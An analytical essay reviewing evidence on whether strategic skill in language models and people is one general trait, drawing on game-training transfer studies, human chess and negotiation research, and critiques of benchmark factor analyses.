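Sokoban training nearly doubled the Tetris score and more than doubled the WebShop score, so some of what the model learned was useful in very different tasks. We can learn little from the maths result, because the model already solved 89.5 percent of the problems and had almost no room to improve. Both copies had plenty of room to improve on the database test, but they got worse.

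Sokoban training tripled the model's score on the 2D version of Blocksworld but did not improve its score on the text version. If the two versions differ only in how they present the blocks, the model probably got better at reading grids, not at planning. These tasks also have no opponent.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), models trained by playing tic-tac-toe, the miniature Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. Their scores on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly maths and science, improved by up to 10.5 percent, although the training included no maths problems. They also scored higher on all eight than models trained to imitate expert games. *SPIRAL* traces three habits from the games to the maths solutions: spotting patterns, calculating expected values and working through cases one by one.

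This is evidence of a shared ability, but it supports the general-capability view at least as well as the idea of a strategic trait. If practising poker makes a model better at competition maths, the practice improved something that isn't specific to strategy.

Later work has tested transfer to other games, usually ones similar to the training games. In *Strat-Reasoner* (2026), training on tic-tac-toe improved play in Connect Four, and training on Kuhn poker improved play in Leduc Hold'em, which adds cards and a second round of betting. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports one case of transfer to a less similar game, in which a model trained only on tic-tac-toe improved at Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game. The model may have become better at planning ahead, as the researchers suggest, or at following the format of a turn-based game.

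*Stratagem* (2026) refines SPIRAL's method and compares the two on games that neither had practised. Its model scored 0.20 higher than SPIRAL's in the simple games Snake and Pig Dice, but only 0.08 higher in Truth and Deception, which depends on misleading another player. Both models had trained through self-play, so these differences measure the effect of the refinement, not of the training as a whole. No published study seems to have trained a model purely on calculation games and then measured its gains in Werewolf or free-form bargaining.

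### Practice at social games

Training can also start with social skills. Before trying this, *SocialGym* tested a method that takes fewer resources and leaves the model unchanged. A model plays ten games against itself, reads the transcripts and writes a strategy playbook, which it receives at the start of later games. The playbook can come from the same game or from different ones, so the method also tests whether strategic lessons carry over between games.

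With a playbook from the same game, GPT-5-mini gained an average of 51 Elo points across three hidden-role games (95 percent interval 16 to 90). Nearly all of the gain came from Werewolf, where the wolves' win rate rose from 37 to 67 percent, while Spyfall and Resistance barely changed. Qwen3-32B gained an average of 22 points, with an interval that includes zero. With playbooks written from the other two games, Qwen3-32B lost 45 points, probably not by chance, and GPT-5-mini lost 13, which could be chance.

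Bad advice could hurt players more than good advice helped them. When GPT-5-mini wrote a playbook from the rules alone and revised it without playing, its average fell by 157 points. The playbook's advice was to cast test votes to see who defended whom, and villagers who followed it cast only 48 percent of their votes against a werewolf, down from 68 percent. These results show that written lessons transfer poorly between social games, but a player who fails to apply written advice can still have a general skill.

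Changing the model's weights worked better. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on Werewolf and two other games with secret teams. Each model first learned to imitate winning players' turns, then played against a stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning. It played each deal eight times, and the researchers compared the eight results with one another, which removes some of the luck of the deal. The table shows win rates against Gemma before and after the reinforcement learning, and the change in Elo rating in hidden-role games against nine other models.

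| Model | Three training games | Three other hidden-role games | Hidden-role Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49% → 81% | 33% → 37% | +122 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57% → 81% | 40% → 54% | +71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% → 82% | 48% → 56% | +62 |

The gains on unpractised games are much smaller than those on the training games, and they are easily lost. He and colleagues reported results for the 4B model from the checkpoint that did best on the unpractised games. After 60 more updates, its win rate on those games had fallen from 54 to 45 percent, while its results on the training games kept improving. A full repeat of the run ended at 38 percent, no better than before the reinforcement learning, though ten shorter runs all ended with some gain.

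Two of the three model sizes also improved at bargaining. None changed significantly in bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, in games of alliances, or in simple two-choice games such as Prisoner's Dilemma. This is roughly the pattern to expect if Werewolf and bargaining both depend on understanding and persuading others, as the several-skills view holds. But the test could have missed moderate gains in the other games. The 4B model's overall rating over 17 games has a margin of error of about 24 points, which implies roughly 50 points for a family of four games. A 40-point gain at bluffing, more than half the gain in hidden-role games, could easily go undetected.

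Some of what the models learned was also specific to Gemma. When the 4B model had to find the hidden players, its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training, rose from 41 to 57 percent. When it played on the hidden side, its win rate rose from 52 to 74 percent against Gemma but stayed at 37.5 percent against Qwen. The trained models had learned to pool information and coordinate their votes, which works against any opponent, but their deception seems to have exploited Gemma's habits.

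*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a separate model in each of six negotiation settings, including haggling over a price, dividing goods and scheduling a meeting. He and colleagues summarise the results as showing that training in one setting helped most in settings with a similar structure of interaction. They also cite Sarangi and Salam, who trained small models to track what characters in a story believe and found that the skill didn't carry over when the structure of the task changed.

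### Predicting people before and after chatbot training

The training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot can make it worse at predicting human players' decisions, which is one part of opponent modelling. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and its aligned version, also trained to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. The researchers gave each model the record of a game up to a human player's decision and measured the probability it assigned to each option, such as "accept" or "reject". For each version, the table counts the pairs in which its probabilities correlated better with what people did.

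| Human decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Buying from a seller who may be lying | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, and the aligned models won most of the other comparisons in the table. The advantage also reversed within the bargaining game. In the first round, the aligned version did better in 61 pairs and the base version in 32, but from the second round on, the base version did better in 82 pairs and the aligned version in 4.

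Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people should act and how they do. In a one-shot game, people's choices follow game theory fairly well (the correlation with equilibrium play is 0.62), and aligned models' predictions are closer to equilibrium than those of base models. After a few rounds, people retaliate and return favours. Training that rewards fair and agreeable answers may make a model underestimate this behaviour. The gap in bargaining was larger among the bigger models in the study, so scale alone probably won't close it.

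If strategic capability is a single trait, training should raise both kinds of prediction or lower both, but here they moved in opposite directions. Riemer and colleagues had already found signs in Llama 2 that chatbot training can weaken prediction. However, the new result covers prediction, not play, and the models had to predict without any written reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers might correctly predict what the aligned versions missed.

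Shapira and colleagues believe that aligned models may also still know how people behave and just not express it by default. But telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help. With that instruction, the base versions still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Most of the training at issue taught models to follow instructions and give agreeable answers, so the finding doesn't show that training in mathematics or code would have the same effect.

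### Separate skills or missing rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A program can check a proof or run some code, but nobody can easily check whether a negotiator got the best deal available or read the other side correctly, so developers have concentrated on tasks with checkable answers. The *SocialGym* researchers suspect that current training improves general reasoning and the ability to answer questions about what others know more than it improves bluffing or bargaining. If so, the uneven skills of today's reasoning models may reflect what developers rewarded rather than the limits of what one ability can do.

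He and colleagues' experiments support part of this explanation, because social play improved a lot once winning earned a reward. But the reward has to be informative. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports unstable results in six hidden-role games when models were also rewarded only for winning. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training and then fell to 0.38. A win depends on teammates, opponents and luck as well as on the player, so it is a poor guide to which remarks or votes were good. He and colleagues may have avoided this problem by first training models to imitate winning players and by replaying each deal.

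When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded models for correctly identifying the hidden players, the gains were much steadier. In the game Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 55 to 78 percent. In Werewolf, a combined measure of how many wolves it found and how few innocents it accused rose from 0.42 to 0.53 after one day of discussion and from 0.34 to 0.75 after three. The larger gain after three days suggests that the model learned to use accumulating evidence and didn't just learn the answer format. Rewarding models for swaying votes also worked, but less reliably.

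A badly chosen reward can even weaken a skill. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models that had learned by imitation to turn down bad deals became less selective after reinforcement learning. The reward was zero whether a model accepted a bad offer or walked away, so it did not discourage a buyer who valued an item at 60 from paying 70, a loss of 10.

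The lack of checkable answers is a good explanation of why social skills lag behind, but the lag is still evidence against a single trait. If training in mathematics and code strengthened a trait behind all strategic tasks, bargaining and bluffing should improve without being rewarded directly. A skill that improves only when training rewards it directly is, for practical purposes, a separate skill. Defenders of the single trait can still reply that narrow training on small models teaches mostly tricks, and that the much broader training of leading models might improve the trait itself. None of the game-training experiments here used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, so they can't rule this out.

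The maths results are another problem for that defence. Practice at small games carried over to maths benchmarks about as readily as it has to distant games, which is what we would expect if the practice improved general capability. To distinguish a strategic trait from general capability, researchers could train a model on poker and then compare its gains in bargaining and mathematics, using tests with similar loadings on general capability and similar room to improve. If there is a strategic trait, bargaining should improve more, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

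## Whether strategic skill is one trait in people

Spearman based the general factor he proposed in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) on tests of people. He thought of it as a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes broad agreement among researchers that mental abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. Narrower abilities lower in the hierarchy still improve long-range predictions about people.

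Strategic skill could be one of those narrower abilities. If so, good chess players would tend to be better negotiators than their intelligence alone would predict. But most studies cover only one kind of task, so they provide more evidence on how each task relates to intelligence than on how the tasks relate to one another.

### Chess and intelligence

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of half a century of research on chess.

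| Ability | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Numerical ability | 0.35 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| Comprehension and knowledge | 0.22 |
| Verbal ability | 0.19 |
| Visuospatial ability | 0.13 |

All of the correlations are positive, but even numerical ability, the strongest correlate, accounts for only about 12 percent of the variance in chess skill. Visuospatial ability has the weakest correlation, which is surprising because chess is a spatial game. Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016) presents the findings as a refutation of the theory that expertise comes only from intensive training. That seems fair, but with correlations this small, practice could still explain much of the difference in skill.

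Among ranked players, the correlation between intelligence and chess skill was only 0.14. One possible reason is range restriction, because ranked players may differ less in skill than players in general. Suppose intelligence and chess skill correlate at r among all players, and a study includes a group whose skill varies u times as much as everyone's, measured by the standard deviation. If both traits follow a bell curve, the correlation within the group is roughly

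r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²).

If the correlation among all players is 0.5, it would be about 0.21 among the best 5 percent, because their skill varies only 0.37 times as much.

By the same formula, a correlation of 0.24 would drop to 0.14 in a group that varied a little under 60 percent as much. Burgoyne and colleagues, quoted in ACSH's *Chess Success*, suggest that strong players may all be fairly bright, which would have a similar effect. But intelligence might also matter less once players know a lot about the game, and we can't tell from the lower correlation alone which explanation is right. In an interview, *Intelligent People Tend To Be More Skilled in Chess*, the researchers say the link still exists among skilled players and that the very highest levels need further study.

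Selection can also make two unrelated traits appear to trade off. Suppose chess skill is the sum of intelligence and practice, which matter equally and are unrelated among players in general. Among the best 5 percent of players, the two would correlate at about −0.76, because anyone in that group with unremarkable intelligence must have practised a great deal. Something similar could happen if researchers tested only language models with a high average score over chess and bargaining. The models best at chess would tend to score lower at bargaining, even if the two skills were unrelated across all models.

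### Depth of reasoning from one game to another

To find out whether strategic skill carries over from one game to another, researchers have to give the same people several games. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) had 116 students at Ohio State University play ten two-player games of two kinds. They estimated how many steps of reasoning each student used, much as in the beauty contest described earlier. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to the level below.

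In one of the four undercutting games, both players pick a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number, or by picking exactly one less than the other's number when that number is 4 or lower. Against a random opponent, 4 is the best choice. A player who expects 4 picks 3, a player who expects 3 picks 2, and so on down to 1.

The six guessing games need more arithmetic. In one of them, the first player can guess any number from 100 to 500 and earns the most by matching 0.7 times the other player's guess. The other player can guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the first player's guess. At level 1, the first player expects the other player to guess 600, the midpoint of the other player's range, and so guesses 420. At level 2, the first player expects the other player to assume a guess of 300 and answer with 390, and so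 guesses 273. At level 3, the first player guesses 382.

The table shows how well students' levels persisted, based on figures from the study's 2012 draft. For the last column, the researchers estimated one level per student for each kind of game.

| | Between undercutting games | Between guessing games | From one kind to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at the same level both times | 57.6% | 34.7% | 27.3% |
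| Expected if levels were random | 26.3% | 31.1% | 29.4% |
| Pairs of students who swapped order, per pair who kept it | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.10 |

Students were fairly consistent in the undercutting games. A student who reasoned more deeply than another in one game was more than three times as likely to do so again in the next game as to reason less deeply than the other. Students showed almost no such consistency in the guessing games. Who reasoned more deeply in one kind of game did not help predict who would do so in the other.

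The guessing games measured students' levels poorly, which weakens this evidence against a general strategic trait. Only 14 percent of guesses exactly matched what any level above 0 predicts, so the researchers had to assign most of the others to the level that fitted best. Students' levels hardly agreed from one guessing game to another, so they could not have agreed closely with levels in the undercutting games, whatever the students' underlying skill.

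Level also differs from skill. Level-2 students had the highest expected earnings because most of their opponents were at level 1. Good players should therefore change level when they expect different opponents, so a constant level could be a sign of inflexible play. Comparing students' earnings in the two kinds of game would test more directly whether skill carries over.

Some of the changes in level from game to game seem systematic. In *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication*, Zhao (2020) made reasoning harder for some people by giving them something else to keep in mind, and also varied people's beliefs about their opponents. Their levels changed across these conditions. Among the more cognitively capable people, the changes mostly fitted a model in which players choose how far to reason. A person's level may therefore vary because they use a stable ability only when it seems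 worth the effort.

Instructions may also affect how people play. In an earlier experiment with the same guessing games, students had to pass a test on finding best responses before they could play, and 48.9 percent of their guesses exactly matched a level's prediction. Georganas and colleagues think that the longer instructions or the test prompted students to reason this way. They suggest that people have several rules of thumb for games and that the situation determines which one they use.

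They also cite an experiment with 22 games of one type. People's average level in the first half of the games explained 37 percent of the variance in their average level in the second half, which implies a correlation of about 0.6. Like the undercutting results, this supports a stable skill within one type of game, but it doesn't show that the skill extends to other types.

### What the quizzes predicted

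Before the games, the students took five quizzes. They answered ten intelligence questions, recalled strings of digits, judged emotions from photographs of eyes and worked on a puzzle about making an offer for a company. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions whose obvious answers are often wrong.

The total quiz score had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with expected earnings across the ten games. When the researchers analysed the quizzes together, only the Cognitive Reflection Test was clearly linked to earnings. Each extra point on its ten-point scale was associated with about 68 cents more in earnings, while most students could expect to earn tens of dollars.

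The quizzes were not much better at predicting levels. Students at the lowest levels in the undercutting games did worse at reading emotions, and reflection scores differed between levels in the guessing games. But the researchers made ten such comparisons (five quizzes and two kinds of game), and if these were independent, luck would produce at least two significant results about one time in twelve. The two results could therefore be due to chance, though someone who believes in separate skills might take the first as a sign of opponent modelling and the second as a sign of calculation.

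The quizzes may also have been too short to measure much. Scores on mental tests normally correlate with each other, but these barely did. Studies with other tests have found clearer links between test scores and play. In one that Georganas and colleagues cite, people who scored higher on a 20-minute test of cognitive ability made choices considerably closer to equilibrium in a beauty contest. In another, 67 people played three games against a computer that always made the equilibrium choice, and those with better short-term memory found the best response more often (Kendall rank correlation of 0.25). General ability probably helps people reason about games, though the effect seems modest.

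The experiment also tested opponent modelling by having each student choose separately against a random opponent, against the session's top quiz scorer and against its bottom scorer. In the undercutting games, some students reasoned further against the top scorer than against the bottom one. Neither quiz scores nor reasoning levels predicted which students would make this adjustment. In the guessing games, the students as a group did not adjust.

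### Negotiators and their partners

In the 2013 meta-analysis *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits all helped predict how negotiations turned out. Researchers had long believed that individual differences had little effect, a belief Sharma and her colleagues trace to an early review based on limited data.

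*In Search of Master Negotiators* (2023) cites strong evidence, including a 2008 study led by Hillary Anger Elfenbein, that some people consistently negotiate better than others. But it says scholars have no generally accepted way to measure a negotiator's performance.

The choice of measure affects whether intelligence seems to matter. Negotiators can create value by finding trades that benefit both sides, for instance when one cares most about price and the other about the delivery date. They can also claim value by taking a larger share. In Elfenbein's research, highly intelligent negotiators created more value but claimed slightly less of it, according to Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so intelligence made no significant difference to a negotiator's own result. A study that scored only the total value of the deal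 would have concluded that intelligence matters.

Results also depend on who is negotiating with whom. Suppose Ana gets an unusually good price from Carl, although neither of them does especially well or badly against other people. Something about the pairing may favor Ana, or she may have been lucky. Having them negotiate again wouldn't show which, because both would remember the first time. *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem with twins. If Ana's twin also gets an unusually good price from Carl's twin, the pairing is a more likely explanation than luck.

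WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018) describes a study that recruited 124 pairs of twins at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. The researchers worked with four pairs at a time and split each pair between two tents. In each tent, two people sold fictional furniture to the other two, and each twin dealt with the siblings of the people their own twin dealt with.

The pairing explained more of the variation in the economic results than the individual negotiators did. But individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in how people felt about the negotiation as the pairing did. Twins are not exactly alike, so the method probably underestimates both influences on the economic results. The study also covered only one kind of bargaining, dividing a fixed amount. Still, if the pairing matters this much, one rating per negotiator will often predict poorly who does better against whom,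 as with the cycles among game programs.

People may be more consistent in how they negotiate than in what they earn from it. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft had people negotiate with several partners in turn and found that each person behaved similarly with all of them. The same behaviour could work well with one partner and badly with another.

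### How far this carries over to language models

The human studies neither establish a general strategic trait nor rule one out. Even a clear answer for people would not settle the question for language models, because a factor describes differences within a particular population. People differ in their genes, schooling and practice, while models differ in their training data, size and release date. In the table, numerical ability is the best predictor of chess skill in people. But if all leading models did arithmetic perfectly, arithmetic ability could not predict which of them played chess best, even if they all relied on it to play.

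Practice probably makes a person's skills more uneven than training makes a model's. Someone who spends ten years on chess has less time to learn to negotiate, whereas a developer can train one model on both chess and negotiation.

The range of ability differs too. Georganas and colleagues tested students at a single university, while the models in Epoch AI's data span several years of progress. The formula for range restriction implies that the correlation of 0.24 between fluid reasoning and chess skill would be 0.60 in a population three times as varied, with everything else unchanged. Models' scores could therefore correlate much more strongly than people's, even if the tasks had no more in common.

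For the same reason, a strategic trait might be easier to detect in people. If chess and bargaining both correlated at 0.24 with general intelligence and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.06. A correlation of 0.3 in a large sample would clearly exceed that. In the earlier example for language models, general capability alone produced a correlation of 0.64, which makes any additional strategic trait much harder to detect.

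Negotiation results suggest that the pattern may differ between the two populations. In *GENSTRAT*, skill at the betting games was more closely associated with taking a larger share of each deal than with raising its total value. Elfenbein's research found roughly the reverse for intelligence. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies used different negotiations and skill at betting games is not the same as intelligence.

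Language models have one practical advantage over people as test subjects. Researchers can run the same negotiation between the same two models hundreds of times, with no memory carried over between runs, and so measure how much the result depends on the pairing.

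## Whether the common factor is an ability or a product of how models are built and compared

A model from 2026 usually beats one from 2023 at chess, bargaining and law exams, and it could do so even if those tasks had no skill in common. Factor analysis uses only the correlations between scores, so it can't distinguish a shared ability from separate improvements that happened over the same period. To distinguish them, researchers have to hold the other causes fixed and see how much correlation remains.

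### Release date and size

Suppose chess and bargaining require separate skills, but newer models are better at both, and a model's release date accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each score. Each score then correlates with date at √0.8, or 0.894, so the two scores correlate with each other at 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8. Controlling for date gives a partial correlation of (0.8 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), which is zero. Someone who saw only the 0.8 correlation would probably conclude that the tasks share an ability.

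A trend this strong also makes a positive manifold inevitable. If two scores correlate with date at a and b, their correlation with each other can't be lower than ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). This minimum is above zero whenever date accounts for more than half the variance in each score. A positive manifold is therefore weak evidence of a shared ability in a pool that spans many years.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how much of the general factor remains after controlling for release date. He collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five of his core tests, which cover exam questions, school maths, competition maths, coding and graduate-level science. For each test, he fitted a straight line of score against release date, then correlated the residuals across tests. Release date explained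 between 47 percent (school maths) and 72 percent (science) of the variance in scores.

After the adjustment, all ten correlations among the five tests were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Krakauer gives the average correlation before the adjustment as 0.82, but that figure seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component that explains 90 percent of the variance in five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the drop is larger than he reports.

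Date matters most for the least similar tests. On its own, it would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, between school maths and science. Their partial correlation with date held fixed is 0.47, which implies an original correlation of about 0.76. Date therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of that correlation, though the two tests also share something besides date.

If models improved over time because a general ability grew, controlling for date also removes some of the variation due to that ability. A correlation that survives the control is good evidence of a link beyond shared progress, but a general ability could still exist even if the correlation disappears.

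Size poses the same problem, and Kearns tested for it in 4,395 open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He used 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicts.

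Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusion that stands in for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of his data gave one dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the common variance. When he added size to the statistical model and transformed the scores to allow for S-shaped growth, the two largest factors explained 41 and 36 percent. But the transformed scores give nearly the same split, 41 and 37 percent, without size, so the split seems to come mainly from the transformation. His statistical model also lets the factors correlate, so a broader factor could still underlie them.

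Kearns's prediction test is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the factor is only size. He set aside each task in turn and predicted the scores of the best fifth of models on it. Predictions from principal components of the other 18 tasks had an average squared error of 1.5, compared with 3.6 for predictions from size, which were less accurate on all 19 tasks. His own factors had a slightly lower error than the components, 1.2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

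### One ability, or many that developers pay for together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same general component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve performance by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of the work. If rich developers spend heavily on chess, bargaining and coding, and poor developers spend little on any of them, the general component measures how much developers spend.

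The history of AI includes examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts the "Claudiness" component as weak evidence that the common factor is contingent on how models are built, because Anthropic concentrated on coding tasks in which the model works through many steps alone, and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

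Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. This may be stronger evidence for the contingent world, because such spending would make less sense if improving one ability improved everything. But practice in one environment could also carry over to other tasks, and then the spending would fit either world.

Godfrey Thomson proposed a third possibility in 1916, the sampling model described earlier, in which many small independent abilities produce what looks like a general factor. A little algebra shows why. Suppose there are N such abilities, test i draws on a random share pᵢ of them, and a score is the sum of the abilities the test draws on. Tests i and j then have about pᵢpⱼN abilities in common, and their correlation is

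rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

This is the one-factor formula, with √pᵢ as the loading. If chess drew on 49 percent of the abilities and bargaining on 36 percent, their loadings would be 0.7 and 0.6, and their scores would correlate at 0.42. A high loading would mean only that a test uses many of the small abilities.

Krakauer relates this to a distinction in psychology between the general factor as a statistical summary and as a cause. In theories like Thomson's, the general factor is a summary but not a cause. The same is true in the contingent world, but there the correlations come from what developers buy, whereas in Thomson's model they come from overlap between the tests. The explanations therefore predict different results from controls and from training.

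| Explanation | Correlation with date, size and developer spending fixed | Effect of chess training on bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| One ability (deep) | Remains, unless these fully determine the ability | Improves, if the training raises the ability |
| Many abilities bought together (contingent) | Falls towards zero | None |
| Overlapping small abilities (Thomson) | Remains | Improves as far as the two tasks overlap |

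A chess score would be informative about bargaining under both Thomson's model and the deep view, so the choice between them hardly matters for forecasting. If the correlation is instead contingent on developers' choices, the forecast works only as long as developers keep investing in both skills. It would fail for a specialist such as the chess model QUEEN, and for any general model whose developer stopped investing in negotiation.

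Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have seen, to find out whether the scores still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. *GENSTRAT*'s generated games come fairly close to such a test, and results on them still roughly followed LMArena's ranking. Betting with cards is a familiar kind of task, though, so this is only weak evidence that the common factor is an ability.

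### How the choice of models and tests affects the factor

Of Krakauer's 39 models, 29 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models from one developer share much of their training, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Suppose researchers test 40 models, ten from each of four developers, on two unrelated skills, and differences between developers account for 70 percent of the variance in each skill. The standard error of the correlation between the skills would be about 0.39, roughly the same as with seven or eight unrelated models, compared with 0.16 for 40 unrelated models.

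Game Arena has the same weakness, since at least 25 of its 39 models come from Anthropic, Google and xAI. The correlations between its board games are therefore less certain than they would be with 39 unrelated models.

Collections of open models are larger, but their models are even more closely related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries from the leaderboard Kearns used, many of which were adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Who submitted a model accounted for about 9 percent of the variance in scores, twice as much as the model's architecture did. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data, computing power and methods that the leaderboard doesn't record.

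When they ranked the models again by general factor, with controls for such influences, about 90 percent of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1 percent kept its place there. The general factor seems to separate strong models from weak ones reliably without showing which strong model is best. *GENSTRAT*'s new games gave a similar result.

Missing scores make the sample of models less representative. Fewer than half of the cells in Krakauer's table contain a score. Early models lack scores on tests that didn't exist yet, and later models often lack scores on tests that developers no longer report. The 19 models with complete results therefore come mostly from the middle of the period.

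The tests aren't a random sample either. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract the most attention when the best models fail them. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks chosen because no model had beaten the average human rater on them. Once the top models approach full marks on a test, it stops separating them and researchers replace it. A battery assembled this way contains mostly tests on which scores rise from low to high, and it tends to leave out tasks on which newer models do no better than older ones. Such tasks would weaken the general factor. *GENSTRAT* partly avoids this bias, because Shadarevian and colleagues selected its games before any language model had played them.

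With so few models, changes in the factor over time are hard to interpret. In Krakauer's data, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77 percent among those from April to September 2024. He concludes that developers had begun to specialise. But each period has only seven models with complete scores. The later figure implies an average correlation of about 0.72, which has a standard error of about 0.2 with seven models, so the decline could easily be chance. In the next period, when reasoning models appeared, he has just four models, too few for his significance test.

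Krakauer also argues that models trade some skills off against others, because most of the correlations turn negative once he removes the first component, with an average of −0.24. But the first component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone forces an average correlation of about −0.25.

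The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition maths and science still correlate at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school maths and coding at 0.53. The same groups appear when only date is held constant, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.90 within the groups but 0.47 between school maths and science. Subtracting models' overall strength from their game ratings should produce the same artefact, so a negative correlation between the remaining chess and bargaining scores wouldn't show that one skill comes at the expense of the other.

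### Comparing one factor with many

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, which covered instructions, mixed reasoning, maths, science, story puzzles and professional knowledge. In the table, misfit measures how far the correlations implied by a structure are from the real ones, so lower is better. Prediction is the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one, calculated on answers not used to fit it.

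| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Related benchmark factors, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus related benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

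The structure in the bottom row fits best but predicts much worse than most of the others, a sign that it has fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, which fits and predicts well. For strategic tasks, the equivalent would be general capability plus narrower skills.

When the questions were also shuffled so that each supposed benchmark contained a random mixture, the more flexible structures could still fit well. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a structure's groups are real. Researchers who want to divide games into calculation and talk should check that their division fits clearly better than a random division of the same games.

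The general factor rose steeply and consistently with model size. The knowledge factor also rose, but most other benchmark factors barely changed. Training choices had their clearest effect on the narrower instruction factor, where models tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 higher. Those models also scored 1.03 lower on the story-puzzle factor, though that estimate was much less stable. These results look like a mixture of the two possibilities, with size raising performance broadly and developers' training choices shaping particular skills.

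### The case of creativity

Researchers have tested whether another supposed trait, creativity, is separate from general capability. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, gave 83 models 67 sets of text tasks in six domains, including brainstorming, stories and humour. One factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance between models. To check whether this factor was just reasoning, they gave the models letter puzzles with shuffled alphabets, where memorised patterns don't help. After they removed the part of each domain score that the puzzles predicted, one factor still accounted for 76.8 percent.

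The creativity factor would have survived this control whatever it measured, because the puzzles correlate with the overall creativity score at only 0.53. The six domains correlate with each other at about 0.78 on average. If the creativity factor were only general capability, each domain would correlate with the puzzles at about 0.47. Controlling for the puzzles would then leave an average correlation of (0.78 − 0.47²) / (1 − 0.47²), or about 0.72, and a first factor with about 76 percent of the variance. Beaty and colleagues found almost exactly that, so their result fits a separate trait and general capability equally well.

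A broader index of general capability correlates with the creativity score at 0.77, but the researchers did not adjust the domain scores for it or hold date or size fixed. Size would be hard to control for because the developers of 41 of the 83 models don't disclose it. Among the other 42, creativity correlates at 0.69 with a model's total number of parameters but at only 0.37 with the number it uses for each word, which in some models is a fraction of the total.

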